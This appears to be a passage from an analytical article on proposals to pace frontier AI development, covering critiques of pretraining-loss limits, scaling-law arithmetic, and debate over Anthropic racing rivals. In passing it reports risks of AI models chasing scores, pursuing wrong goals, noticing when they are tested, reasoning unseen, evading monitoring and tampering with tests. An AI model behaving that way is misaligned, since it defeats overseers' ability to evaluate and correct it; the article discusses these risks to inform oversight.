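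Kaplan also expects companies to manipulate the loss if regulators or rivals hold them to it, an example of Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. For instance, a developer could stop pretraining while the loss is just above the limit and call the rest of the work midtraining. Pachocki acknowledges that the boundaries between training stages can blur.

Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining might even make models less safe, because developers would rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed tasks at that stage can teach an agent to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger models seemed to behave better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models, which may differ in their later training as well as their size,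 and Kaplan warns that models have become more aware of being tested.

He would replace the single threshold with several measures. Companies would test finished models on capability benchmarks, check directly whether the models can evade monitoring, track how much AI is speeding up research, and let outside auditors work inside the company. Companies would also wait before using a frontier model internally to develop its successor, much as Amodei proposed. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. He still thinks companies could catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if they improved their monitoring models at the same rate.

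Kaplan is right that a limit on loss alone would miss a great deal, but Pachocki had already said that loss ignores advances outside pretraining, and he wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Loss also has an advantage over benchmarks because researchers can predict it from small runs. A company can therefore estimate before a large run whether the model will cross the limit, but it gets benchmark scores only after it has trained the model. A workable agreement would probably need limits on both loss and benchmark scores.

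Neither company has proposed a specific threshold. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Diario TI reports that Amodei's essay gives no figures for the capability thresholds he wants written into law.

### What Anthropic's loss curve can reveal about its research

If Anthropic's loss falls faster than before, its pretraining is improving faster. The cause could be better research or simply more compute. A scaling law with an extra term, k, for the efficiency of the methods shows why:

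L = E + A × (k × C)^(−b)

With the invented numbers from the earlier example (E = 1.5, A = 1, b = 0.1, with C in units of 10¹⁸ operations) and k starting at 1, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations has a loss of about 1.75. If the next model has a loss of 1.70, k × C must have risen almost tenfold. The developer might have used ten times as much compute with the old methods, used the same compute with methods ten times as efficient, or roughly tripled both compute and efficiency.

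A reader would need to know how much compute was used for each point on the curve to separate the two. Kaplan has said that most of the 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many far fewer, but that is too vague for this purpose.

Even with that information, outsiders could not tell whether people or Claude had found the better methods. OpenAI's loss curve illustrates the difficulty. thezvi notes that it hardly changed for almost three years, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Coding agents became much more useful at about the same time, but Pachocki gives automation only a small part of the credit. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out.

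A flatter curve would be just as hard to interpret. As the loss approaches its unknown floor, the same gain in efficiency lowers it by less, so research could be speeding up while the curve levels off. Faisal notes that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, so comparing them doesn't help much either.

The curve also responds slowly, because an improvement found in a small experiment affects it only after Anthropic finishes a large run that includes the improvement. If the postponed run starts in January and takes ten weeks, its final loss will not be available before mid-March 2027. That loss could reflect more than seven months of work by Karpathy's team, combined with the work of everyone else in pretraining.

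### Can Anthropic ask for a slower pace while working to go faster?

Anthropic hired Karpathy in May to speed up pretraining research and called for slower progress in September. It does not seem to have announced any change to his team's purpose since. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accuses the company as a whole of racing towards superintelligence in order to set a good example along the way, which he says makes its rivals race too. Elsewhere, he quotes a statement in Anthropic's filing to go public that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

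Amodei replies that one company can't solve the problem by stopping. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that voluntary restraint is inadequate because a single irresponsible company could endanger everyone, so he wants rules that bind all frontier developers.

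Amodei thinks Anthropic can improve other companies' behaviour by competing with them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Karpathy has not publicly given such a reason for joining, so his hire is not a clear example.

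On the forum LessWrong, a commenter called RogerDearnaley put the case for staying in the race into numbers, under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is

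(1/3 × 0.8) + (2/3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.67

Without Anthropic in the race it would be 0.60. But if competition from Anthropic makes every company hurry enough to lower each one's chance by more than about 7 percentage points, the world would be better off without Anthropic. thezvi objects that Anthropic does make others hurry. Nobody has a good estimate of how large that effect is.

A company can want stricter rules for everyone and still compete hard until they exist, just as a manufacturer can campaign for a pollution tax without volunteering to pay it alone. But this only justifies keeping up with rivals, and RogerDearnaley himself describes the ideal speed as neither too fast nor slower than everyone else. A team meant to accelerate pretraining could easily push Anthropic past that speed, especially since METR's figures suggest the company may already be speeding up more than other developers.

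The six-week delay is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a disadvantage. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. However, another LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. A third thought someone inside the company would expose a sham. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, so investors did not seem to regard the delay as a serious loss. Other news may also have moved the price.

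Moving more than 100 people to safety work is a clearer sacrifice, because they can't improve the company's next model in the usual way while they do it. But Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, and Anthropic could reverse them. thezvi also objects that Amodei does not explain how he would know if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely, which makes the promise to stop hard to rely on.

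Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing how it divides its staff and compute between making models more capable and making them safe. METR did not get to finish its own check of the compute.
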